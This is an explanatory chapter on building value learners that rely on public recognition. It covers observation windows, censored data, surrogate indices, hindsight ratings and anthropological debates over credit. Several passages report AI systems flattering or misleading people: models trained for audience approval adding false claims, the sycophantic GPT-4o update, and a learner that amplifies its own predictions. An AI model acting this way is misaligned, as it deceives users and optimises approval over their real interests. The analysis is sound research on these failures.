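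The ten maintainers are harder to study because they all know one another and nobody can divide them into separate worlds. The designer can still collect their private judgments before the meeting. But the learner should record the applause as this group's response on one occasion, since it can't estimate how often the same ten people would have applauded Ben.

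## Choose how long to observe

The applause at the meeting is also a response at a particular time. A month earlier, the maintainers might not have known enough to clap, and in ten years they may think someone else deserved the applause. The learner therefore needs an observation window, the period after an act during which it records what follows.

Suppose an arena produces 100 works, of which 10 gain recognition within three years and 30 within twenty. A learner that observes for three years and treats unrecognized works as worthless will mislabel 20 of those 30. It will still be right about 80 of the 100 works, so an overall accuracy score would make this problem easy to miss. Training on these labels would also teach the learner to avoid whatever the 20 late works have in common, such as being hard to understand at first.

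### Missing data and low weight

A designer may also deliberately give late recognition less weight. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, recognition worth 1 in year t counts as 0.9ᵗ today, or 0.73 in year three and 0.12 in year twenty.

A short observation window and a discount both lower the scores of late works, so a designer can easily choose the wrong remedy. If late works score zero because the window closed after three years, raising the discount factor to 1 changes nothing, since the learner recorded no recognition for the factor to multiply. The learner needs later observations, or at least an estimate of them. If the designer follows every work for twenty years, the data are complete, but the discount might still give late recognition a weight of 0.12. A designer who thinks that is too low has to argue for a different factor, because more data on the works won't settle what it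 should be.

The share of recognition that a three-year window misses depends on the discount. If the early recognition all arrives in year three and the rest in year twenty, the discounted totals are 10 × 0.73 = 7.3 and 20 × 0.12 = 2.4. The window then misses a quarter of the discounted total, compared with two-thirds of the undiscounted total.

The designer also has to decide which date to use when discounting value. Suppose users discover in year twenty that Ana's repair has been preventing crashes all along. If recognition is evidence of value, they have learned about benefits that began at once, most of which should be discounted only a little. On Turner and Graeber's view, the repair's worth becomes actual only in year twenty, so all of it is multiplied by the factor of 0.12.

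### Papers that wait decades

Science has the best records of late recognition, because citations are dated. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little attention for years and then a great deal. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) studied 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, and separately 384,649 physics papers, all with at least one citation.

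Earlier researchers had set arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper must sleep. Ke and colleagues instead draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measure how far the real history falls below the line. If c(t) is the number of citations in year t and ℓ(t) is the height of the line, the "beauty coefficient" is

B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t))

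with the sum running from publication to the best year. A paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 has a line at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so B = 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. If its citations had risen steadily along the line, B would be 0. The year in which the history lies farthest from the line counts as the awakening.

The highest score, 11,600, went to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis began to rise sharply the same year. For the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics, the rise began in 1994, so even a reputation like Einstein's doesn't guarantee a paper early attention.

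Ke and colleagues found that scores ranged continuously from very low to very high, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and other papers. When they randomly shuffled the citations in the physics data, keeping each paper's total, no score exceeded 30, whereas one real physics paper scored 1,722. Among the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so recognition often depended on reaching a different audience.

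*Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, a 2018 study of 852,919 papers, also suggests that how late recognition comes depends on the audience. It calculated each paper's delay once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.09, so a single observation window would suit at most one of the two audiences.

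None of this shows what share of good work gets late recognition, which a designer needs to know to estimate how much a short window will miss. Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield examined about half a million papers in 2004 and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. The two findings are compatible, because a tiny share of 22 million papers is still a lot of papers.

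Garfield introduced the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 paper. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found that other people cited that paper only 10 times up to 2004, and that its citations picked up in 2007. By Garfield's own later test, which allows at most 10 citations in the first ten years, the paper's recognition wasn't delayed, because it had 21 citations by 1990. But 16 of those came from Garfield himself, and they shouldn't count if recognition has to come from other people.

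Shorter delays matter too. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) reports that 66.7% of Italian biology papers from 2001 had been cited by the end of 2003, and 77.8% by the end of 2008. So a third of the papers still uncited at the end of 2003 were cited in the next five years.

The length of the observation window can reverse a comparison between kinds of work. *The citation disadvantage of clinical research* (2019) scores biomedical papers on a scale from basic to clinical. One step toward the clinical end is associated with 53% lower odds of being among the most-cited 1% after three years, 17% lower odds after ten, and 8% higher odds after fifteen. A learner that stopped observing at three years would advise an ambitious researcher to avoid clinical work. Similar problems may arise elsewhere, since *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025)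 suggests that research communities may need time to build on papers that open new areas of research.

### Treat silence as undecided

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has died or recovered, and they call the unfinished cases censored. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* explains that a case may be censored because too little time has passed. The standard method, by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, includes each patient's data for as long as researchers observed that patient.

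Return to the 90 works without recognition after three years. Suppose 45 of them are too new for anyone to follow further, and 10 of the other 45 gain recognition by year twenty. A simple count finds 20 successes in 100. Kaplan and Meier would multiply the share still unrecognized in each period:

90/100 × 35/45 = 0.70

We therefore estimate that 30% of works gain recognition within twenty years. The estimate relies on the newer works being like the older ones, and will be wrong if, say, the internet has made recognition faster.

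For a single work, the learner needs the chance that recognition is still to come. Advertisers have a version of this problem, because a customer may click on an advertisement today and buy next month. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes models that label a click a success only once a purchase occurs and otherwise leave it unlabeled. A second model estimates the delay, often with an exponential curve. If p is the chance of eventual recognition and λ sets how quickly it arrives, then after t years of silence the remaining chance is

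p·e^(−λt) / [1 − p + p·e^(−λt)]

With p = 0.33 and λ = 0.12, the model reproduces our 10 works recognized by year three and 30 by year twenty. Lack of recognition becomes evidence against a work gradually, since the chance that an unrecognized work will still gain recognition is 26% after three years, 13% after ten and 4% after twenty.

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) compared ways of handling unfinished cases, mostly on synthetic data. Counting them as failures left a classifier's error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the lowest possible, even with 6,400 examples. Discarding them did no better, because cases that finish quickly differ from those that finish slowly. Two methods that corrected for the delay eliminated nearly all the extra error, but the better one was given the true delay pattern, which nobody running a software project would know.

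### Predict late recognition from early signs

A designer who can't wait twenty years might look for early results that predict late ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early results into one prediction. The index is the average long-term outcome, Y, among past cases with the same early results, S, and the same background, X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

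A researcher estimates μ from old cases whose long-term outcomes are known, then applies it to a new experiment that has only early results. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group.

This works under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that treatment was assigned at random, at least among people with the same background. Surrogacy means that the early results capture the treatment's entire effect on the long-term outcome. Comparability means that the same early results predict the same long-term outcome in the old data and the new experiment.

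Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California program that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The index estimated 6.1 points using only the first six quarters from Riverside and full records of 13,725 people elsewhere in California. Averaging employment over those six quarters would have given 11.7 points, because the effect later faded. But with only the first three quarters, the index would have given 4.2 points, and the researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year result.

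A change of audience can make the index's predictions wrong. Suppose that in the project's old releases, every ten extra thanks in the first month went with a 5-percentage-point higher chance that specialists still admired the work ten years later. The project now puts authors' names at the top of half its announcements, picked at random, and those get 20 more thanks on average. The index predicts a 10-point gain in lasting admiration. But since the old releases, the project has moved its announcements from a specialist mailing list to a social network. Thanks now come mostly from casual readers, and ten more of them raise the chance of lasting admiration by only 1 point. The true gain is therefore 2 points, 8 fewer than predicted.

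Comparability has failed here, and the designer couldn't tell from the thanks. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions have no testable implications when one dataset lacks the long-term outcome and the other lacks the treatment. Hidden causes are another danger. A maintainer may get both more early thanks and more late honors because they are well known, without the thanks leading to the honors. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses this problem.

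Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used a surrogate index based on the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments to predict the results at day 63. Its statistical conclusions matched those from day 63 about 95% of the time, but it found only 65–79% of the changes that the later results would have justified launching. As with our 100 works, predictions can agree with later results in most cases and still miss many successes.

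*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, including people from 15 online platforms. Most thought that effects rarely change from good to bad over time, though they agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. In one exception, Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. The group was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. The participants generally thought that predictions hold only among experiments of the same kind, and concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

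### Ask again after the consequences

People usually rate an AI system's advice before finding out whether it was any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this teaches the system to raise people's hopes. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model simulates what would happen if the user followed the advice, and the rater sees the result before rating the advice.

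They trained shopping assistants both ways, with a language model simulating the rater and another simulation producing the outcomes. Then 200 people tried the assistants. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products. The "true utility" score was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

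| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that the timing of a judgment matters, at least for purchases with a clear requirement. But the researchers gave buyers the requirement and told them whether the product met it, so no buyer learned this by living with a disappointing television.

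Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading people. That's a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are correct. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but not what programmers will think of Ana's design in twenty years, and simulated audiences have a mixed record even at predicting today's opinions. If the simulator projects present tastes forward, it will predict no recognition for the same 20 works that the short window missed.

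Real hindsight is slower but often feasible. The project could ask maintainers to rate a repair on the day of the release and again a year later, with the crash reports in front of them. If the second ratings consistently differ from the first, the designer knows that early ratings need correcting.

### When recognition is withdrawn

Recognition can end as well as arrive late. The American athlete Jim Thorpe won the pentathlon and decathlon at the 1912 Olympics. In 1913 the International Olympic Committee took the titles away because he had earlier played baseball for money. It made him joint champion in 1982 and sole champion again in 2022. A learner would have got different answers in 1912, 1950 and 2000, although his performances had not changed.

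An ordinary survival model stops at the first recognition, so it would have stopped in 1912. The learner should instead record each change of status, with its date and the audience that made it, because other audiences may be slow to follow. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) measures the time from when a paper is both retracted and cited on Wikipedia until an editor removes the citation or adds a warning. Many citations were still in place without a warning when the study ended. A learner that treated Wikipedia citations as recognition would go on crediting work that its own field had rejected.

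Waiting longer can't prove that nothing more will happen. Some medical models use a survival curve that has flattened to estimate the share of patients who are cured, meaning they will never have the event in question. *No cure for cure models* objects that the end of the curve often rests on few patients and that drawing conclusions about the infinite future from it "seems wishful thinking". *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* aims more modestly for "practically" sufficient follow-up, and assumes that follow-up has been too short unless the data show otherwise. That assumption is a sensible default for a value learner too.

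If recognition detects value, the date matters only because evidence changes. On this view, Thorpe's 1912 performances were still just as good in 1950, so the learner should keep one estimate of them and revise it. The latest judgment isn't always the best, since witnesses die and records disappear.

If recognition realizes value, the question "Was it recognized?" needs a date. The crowd in 1912 recognized Thorpe, and the committee couldn't undo that a year later. But for decades afterward he lacked the standing of a champion, and since he died in 1953, no later decision can give him those years. On this view, whether his worth was realized depends on which time we ask about, though what he achieved on the track need not.

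The committee's 2022 decision was about the 1912 title, so the question "Who was the 1912 champion in 1950?" had one answer in 1950 and has another today. A learner can represent this by storing two dates with each judgment, the date somebody made it and the date it is about. It can then use the latest well-supported judgment to estimate how good the work was, and the full history to describe the standing a person actually had.

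### Choose a window, and act before it closes

The designer should start with the oldest works in the same arena and plot the Kaplan–Meier curve for recognition by the audience that matters. A reasonable window is the time it took for nine-tenths of the works recognized by the end of the record to gain recognition. In our example, that means 27 of the 30 works, which takes about 14 years under the exponential model. For a young project, the designer has to use the curve from an older one and treat the resulting window as a guess.

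A longer wait leaves fewer works old enough to learn from. In one of Gaikwad's simulations, with a fixed period for collecting data, waiting made the labels more accurate but reduced the number of usable examples. The extra error fell from 6.8 percentage points with no wait to almost nothing at a moderate window, then rose again. If waiting for nine-tenths would leave the designer with only a handful of works, a shorter window with a correction for unfinished cases is better. The learner should still follow a random sample of works after the window closes, because it can't find out what the window misses by following only the promising ones.

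The project can't postpone every decision for 14 years. Until the window closes, the learner can act on the remaining chance of recognition, provided it takes more care with irreversible decisions. Suppose the maintainers are considering deleting an old module that no one has praised. Keeping it would lose them 1 in total, and deleting it would lose them 10 if people later came to value it. After three years without praise, the expected loss from deletion is 0.26 × 10 = 2.6, so they should keep it. After ten years the expected loss is 1.3, so they should still keep it, and after twenty it is 0.4, so they can delete it. If they can archive the module with almost no effort, they can remove it from the software today.

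## Check that recognition has not been mistaken for value

Even fourteen years of records can mislead a learner if they record only praise. A designer who no longer trusts choices as evidence of value may build a learner that relies on praise instead and assumes that whatever people celebrate is what matters. Some anthropologists accuse others of making this mistake.

### Who raises the pigs

Melpa-speaking clans around Mount Hagen give each other gifts at ceremonies called moka. Prominent men present each other with pigs, the most important gift. Families raise pigs especially for these exchanges. Husbands and wives share the work, but wives do more of it, and women also do most of the gardening. Only husbands can give the pigs away in public, so only they acquire a "name", or public reputation.

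The anthropologist Lizette Josephides, whose argument Graeber retells in his 2002 book, thought that researchers who focused on the moment of giving missed most of what went on. A ceremony draws attention to the man giving a pig and the man receiving it, and away from whoever fed the pig. People can then come to believe that the giving produces the pig's value.

Strathern says this kind of argument assumes a right to one's product, an idea she traces to private property. In her account, both spouses work on a pig to show their commitment to the marriage. She adds that if women are exploited because men control the pigs, then men are exploited too, because women control crops that men helped to grow. Strathern doesn't deny that Melpa men dominate women, and she allows that an outsider might call the arrangement unjust. But she thinks nobody can say the ceremony hides an injustice unless the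 Melpa would otherwise have had reason to see one.

Graeber thinks this proves less than it seems to, because a Marxist could reply that the ceremony hides the injustice even more deeply than Josephides thought. To rule that out, Strathern would have to hold that no Melanesian could ever imagine choosing freely whom to work for.

His own reply, in the chapter on Turner, is that women who feed pigs are not only fattening animals and maintaining their marriages but also helping to maintain the division between the household, where families raise pigs, and the public sphere, where men exchange them. They also help maintain shared ideas of what a man, a family and a reputation are. A man's name depends on all of this, so women help build the arena in which men win renown, although it largely excludes them. This also weakens the argument about crops, because who controls which product is no longer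 the only thing that matters. Pigs and crops get their worth from the whole arrangement, and men win their names by exchanging pigs.

A designer can learn from the dispute without settling it. Josephides and Strathern disagree about what the women's work entitles them to, but both accept that the women did it. A learner that recorded only the ceremony couldn't represent their disagreement. Strathern's objection is still a useful caution, because finding that a contributor went unthanked doesn't establish that she wants thanks or is owed them.

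### When the token seems to be the source

In the sense Graeber takes from Marx, people fetishize a thing when they treat the power it gets from human activity as its own. Fame then seems to come from the shells that kula partners exchange, and kingship from possessing a royal stool. Graeber adds that people can fetishize actions too, so that a Melpa man's name seems to come from giving a pig.

Jane Fajans, who studied the Baining, suggested a way to avoid this error. She distinguishes exchange, in which property passes from one person to another, from circulation, in which valued qualities pass between people. One often happens without the other. In one place the owner of an heirloom shell may realize its value only by giving it away, in another by displaying it, and in a third by hiding it and making sure that everyone knows about it. A learner that treated exchange as the source of value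 would find no value in the second and third places.

Graeber explains the error with the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who found that young children mistake their own view of the world for the way the world is. Adults do this too when a situation is complicated. A shopper who buys a futon notices that it is comfortable but doesn't see the people who designed and made it, so the comfort seems to belong to the futon itself.

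A learner that observes only public thanks is in the shopper's position. Suppose 10 new faults appear in the project's software each month, and an hour of maintenance removes half a fault, so Ana's 20 hours are just enough. Ben spends 20 hours on presentation, and each hour brings 3 public thanks, nearly all to him. The learner sees that presentation brings 60 thanks a month and maintenance almost none, so it advises the project to move 5 hours from maintenance to presentation. Thanks rise to 75 a month, but 2.5 faults a month now go unrepaired. If users notice nothing until 10 faults have built up, the learner sees encouraging results for four months and may well advise moving more hours in that time. After the crashes begin, users also thank Ben for answering their complaints.

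### Training for approval

#### Three simulated markets

Something similar can happen when developers train language models to win an audience's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

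For each item, a model wrote two messages. A simulated audience of 20 people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, said what they thought of both and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then compared new messages with their sources and looked for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

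| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
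| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed the reported death toll from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to be truthful.

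The increases are often large in relative terms but small in absolute ones. Out of 1,024 items in each test, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which is too small a change to rely on. The rise in its false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much more convincing. Llama's false posts became less common, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

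The results also depended on the type of audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Again, the trained models won more contests, and relative to the untrained models, populism rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by an average of 18%. But disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell slightly.

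To see whether real people would agree with the simulated buyers, El and Zou showed them pairs of Llama's product descriptions, one written before training and one after. In 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), people said the trained model's description made them more likely to buy, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that they were better for buyers, because the question was about buying and not about whether the description was true.

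The simulated audience couldn't punish the false claim about silicone because it saw the pitches but not the product description. El and Zou suggest that real users might do better, since they can draw on outside knowledge. Ana's users are in between. They can tell when the software crashes, but most can't tell whether an announcement credits the right person.

#### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a real product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

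According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the developer adds one new signal and gives it a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher overall, by 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. With both new signals, each at a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so testing the new signals one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

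Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

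The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were private reactions from individuals, not public recognition, so a critic of individualist methods could cite this case as further evidence against those methods. For a designer, though, private approval and public recognition carry the same risk, because both record how people respond to something rather than what it does for them. We also can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

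In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people eventually discover they got bad advice, but it won't help someone who enjoys the flattery for years and never learns how it has harmed them.

### What people gain by praising

Approval can also mislead because the people who give it care about their own reputations. *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (Sisak and Denter, 2026) models this mathematically for news sharing. Each person receives a news item and decides whether to pass it on. Everyone can see the headline, but only some people can check whether the story is genuine. People get nothing from informing others and share only for the sake of their image.

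In one version, people who share stories want to look competent. Those who can check whether a story is genuine share only genuine, surprising ones, because an unsurprising story wouldn't affect anyone's decisions. Those who can't check sometimes share surprising stories anyway, hoping to pass for people who can.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 stories are false, and that 160 of the false stories and 280 of the true ones would surprise the audience. One person in five can check stories, and shares the 280 true surprising ones. The other four each share half of all the surprising stories, 80 false and 140 true. The average person then shares 64 false stories and 168 true ones, so 28% of what people share is false, compared with 20% of what they received, even though everyone was trying to look like a good judge of news. Among surprising stories alone, however, the false share fell from 36% to 28%, because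 some people were checking. Sisak and Denter prove that the false share among surprising stories always falls in this version of the model. Whether the overall false share rises depends on how often false stories are surprising.

In the other version, people want others to know their worldview. People with strong views share headlines that match their views, while moderates stay quiet. Nobody gains by checking a story, so a false one spreads as easily as a true one with the same headline. If the audience leans heavily to one side, it expects to see stories from that side and begins to take silence as opposition. Some moderates then share such stories to avoid being mistaken for opponents.

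When some people are known to share stories to show competence and others to show their worldview, capable people in the second group may behave differently in the model. Under certain conditions, they check the stories that match their worldview and share only the false ones. Sharing a true story might only show that they are good at checking, so sharing a false one is a clearer sign of their worldview.

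Sisak and Denter cite a study of more than 35 million Facebook posts with links, in which about 75% of shares came from people who hadn't clicked the link. This fits the worldview version. Another study found that the wish to look capable was the most important motive for sharing news on Twitter/X, which fits the competence version. The comparison is only suggestive, because it depends on the assumption that Facebook users care more about showing their worldview and Twitter users more about looking competent.

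People may praise work for some of the same reasons they share news, though the two aren't the same. A maintainer who praises one of Ana's most difficult patches may want to show that they understood it, and a user who praises Ben may want to show loyalty to the project. Their praise is then partly evidence about themselves. The private ratings recommended earlier would help the designer detect this.

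### How a learner changes its audience

Once a learner is in use, it also influences the people it learns from. *Constructive Alignment* collects research on how this happens. Even asking people what they want can change the answer. For instance, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. Online platforms also shape which tastes spread through a network by deciding what people see and how prominently.

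Suppose Ana's and Ben's work is equally good, but 55% of this month's thanks happen to go to Ben. The learner arranges the release page and gives more space to whoever gets more thanks. Users then thank each person in proportion to the space that person gets. If the learner makes the ratio of Ben's space to Ana's the square of the previous month's ratio of thanks, Ben's share of the thanks rises from 55% to 60%, 69%, 83% and then 96% over the next four months.

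In Music Lab, listeners influenced one another through the download counts, but here the learner's own choices drive the change. Each month it predicts that Ben will get more thanks than Ana, gives him more space, and turns out to be right, so its predictions will look excellent. Giving each of them space in proportion to last month's thanks would be less harmful, but it would keep Ben at 55% indefinitely, preserving an accidental lead without ever testing it.

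The learner can change the audience's standards as well as what it pays attention to. If newcomers see mostly videos on the release page, they may conclude that making videos is what good contributors do, and they may stop learning maintenance. After a few years, a survey could find that the community sincerely values presentation more. El and Zou raise a similar worry about persuasive language models, which could come to shape the preferences people use to judge them.

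Such influence can be good. *Constructive Alignment* describes an experiment in which researchers added simple automated agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation between particular pairs, and cooperation rose across the whole network. But even when the change is welcome, a designer can't treat the audience's later approval as independent evidence that the learner was right.

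### Values that people can justify

Edelman and colleagues propose a way to keep much of this out of the learner's target. Their thick models of value would start from a definition of values and norms that keeps out addictions, fads and social pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes four kinds of test, which a designer can combine:

- A value has to be part of living well and not just a means to something else. "Acquiring wealth" would fail.
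- It needs a connection to real situations or practices. For a norm, this could mean that the relevant community accepts it or that it helps people cooperate.
- It should have some basic kind of fitness, such as being useful from many points of view, or being something people could justify to one another.
- It should improve on another value, for instance by correcting an error or supplying something the other value left out.

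The fourth test is meant to separate progress from mere change. A model that contains only preferences treats a society's rejection of slavery as a shift in taste, but Edelman and colleagues want a model that can represent the general moral principles behind that rejection.

This would deal with much of the trouble over Ana and Ben. "Getting the most thanks" looks like a means to something else, so it would probably fail the first test. "Keeping the software reliable for people who depend on it" would pass all four tests, even if nobody had ever thanked anyone for it.

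Someone who believes that value depends on recognition might reply that the proposal assumes what is in dispute. To exclude social pressure, the learner has to distinguish it from the ordinary influence of other people, which on Turner and Graeber's account is how anyone comes to have values. A young Kayapo man who hopes to speak in the plaza one day learned that ambition from his village. Edelman and colleagues would ask whether he would endorse the ambition on reflection, and whether a change in his values is an improvement from his own point of view. An individual's considered judgment therefore often settles questions about values, whereas the tests for norms refer to what a community accepts and what its members can justify to each other.

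The moka is a harder case. Suppose a Melpa couple both say that giving pigs generously is part of a good life. The community accepts the practice, it maintains relations between clans, and people can give reasons for it, so it has a good chance of passing the first three tests while the women's work goes unrecognized. The fourth test could reveal the problem, because a norm that honored the people who raised the pigs would supply something the present one lacks. But somebody has to notice the omission and suggest the better norm, and that may not happen if the learner consults only the men who speak at ceremonies. This is the earlier problem of people who are ignored in the arena.

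The proposal gives recognition theorists a reason to reject some of what audiences admire, which their theory lacks. But it doesn't identify the work that audiences overlook. The designer needs a way to do both, and has to look for the overlooked work first, because people can't properly justify or criticize a practice without knowing who keeps it going.

### When audiences honor cruelty

Audiences have also honored things that nobody should want a machine to promote. People have won admiration for humiliating rivals with gifts too large to return, and slave-owning societies have respected slave owners. The Kayapo prize dominance. Graeber explains that they model it on a man's authority over his sons-in-law, who feel "ashamed" in his presence and avoid mentioning food or sex. Older women can dominate their households alongside their husbands but never take a leading part in the plaza's politics.

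An anthropologist can describe what a community admires without recommending it, but a value learner uses what it learns as a goal. If it measured realized value accurately in a community that admired domination, it would help people dominate each other.

Turner and Graeber object to people gathering worth that others produced. Their objection applies to the Kayapo elders and the Melpa husbands, but not to every kind of cruelty. If a crowd cheers a man for mocking a stranger, he hasn't taken credit for anyone else's work. He has still wronged the stranger, and a theory about who gets credit doesn't explain why.

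Disapproval is no more reliable a guide to value than approval. On Gawa, the island Munn studied, senior men make public speeches against witches, whom people imagine secretly devouring the life of others out of envy. The speeches express real values, since a witch is the opposite of a generous host. But a learner that took public condemnation as evidence of harm would try to prevent witchcraft, even though the attacks are imagined.

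A defender of recognition can rightly point out that individual preferences have the same problem, since plenty of individuals have wanted slaves. So both kinds of learner need limits that don't depend on approval, such as the minimum standards that *Position* proposes. Those limits also need to protect people outside the audience, like the stranger in the crowd's joke.

### Five tests for a learner

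A designer can check for most of these failures by experiment. It is best to decide in advance which results would stop the learner's release, because it is hard to argue against release once the approval scores are good, as OpenAI's testers found.

1. **Trace unseen contributors.** Start with a release that users praised and work backward through the code history, the tests and the reviews. Ask each person whose work they relied on. Then remove one person's contributions from a test copy and see what breaks. The learner has failed if the software stops working without Ana's repairs but she has only a few percent of the credit. Dependence alone doesn't prove that work is valuable, since a release may also depend on a badly designed module that someone should have replaced. A large mismatch is a reason to investigate, not an automatic reason to change the scores.

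2. **Randomize visibility.** Take 40 comparable repairs and choose 20 at random to announce prominently, listing the rest in small print. The learner should record more recognition for the announced repairs, but its estimate of how well the repairs work should be about the same for both groups. If it rates the announced ones higher while crash reports fall equally in both, it is mistaking attention for quality.

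3. **Swap the credit.** Give the learner two copies of the same record, identical except that Ana's and Ben's names have changed places. There is no need to mislead any users, because the swap happens only in the test data. The learner has failed if the repair's quality score changes with the name, or if it credits Ben in both copies. Gifts and other personal acts are an exception, since a phone from Ana may mean something different from a phone from Ben.

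4. **Change the audience.** Have the learner evaluate the same work from the users' responses, then from the maintainers', and then from the responses of people who have read the crash reports. Ana's standing should differ between these groups, and if it doesn't, the learner is probably blending their standards together. But its answer to whether the repair stopped the crash should stay the same. If the learner also writes announcements, check them against the facts after training it on each audience. A rise in false claims is a failure even if every audience likes the new announcements better.

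5. **Keep comparison groups the learner does not touch.** Before release, choose some user groups at random in which the learner won't rank work, write announcements or give advice, and keep them separate from the rest. Compare the groups on crashes, hours of maintenance and private ratings as well as thanks. The clearest failure is a rise in thanks where the learner is active while the software gets worse. Another is a growing difference in what people admire that they don't endorse when the designer shows it to them. The comparison has to outlast the delay before neglect becomes visible. In the example of the unrepaired faults, a three-month trial would have reported 25% more thanks and no increase in complaints.
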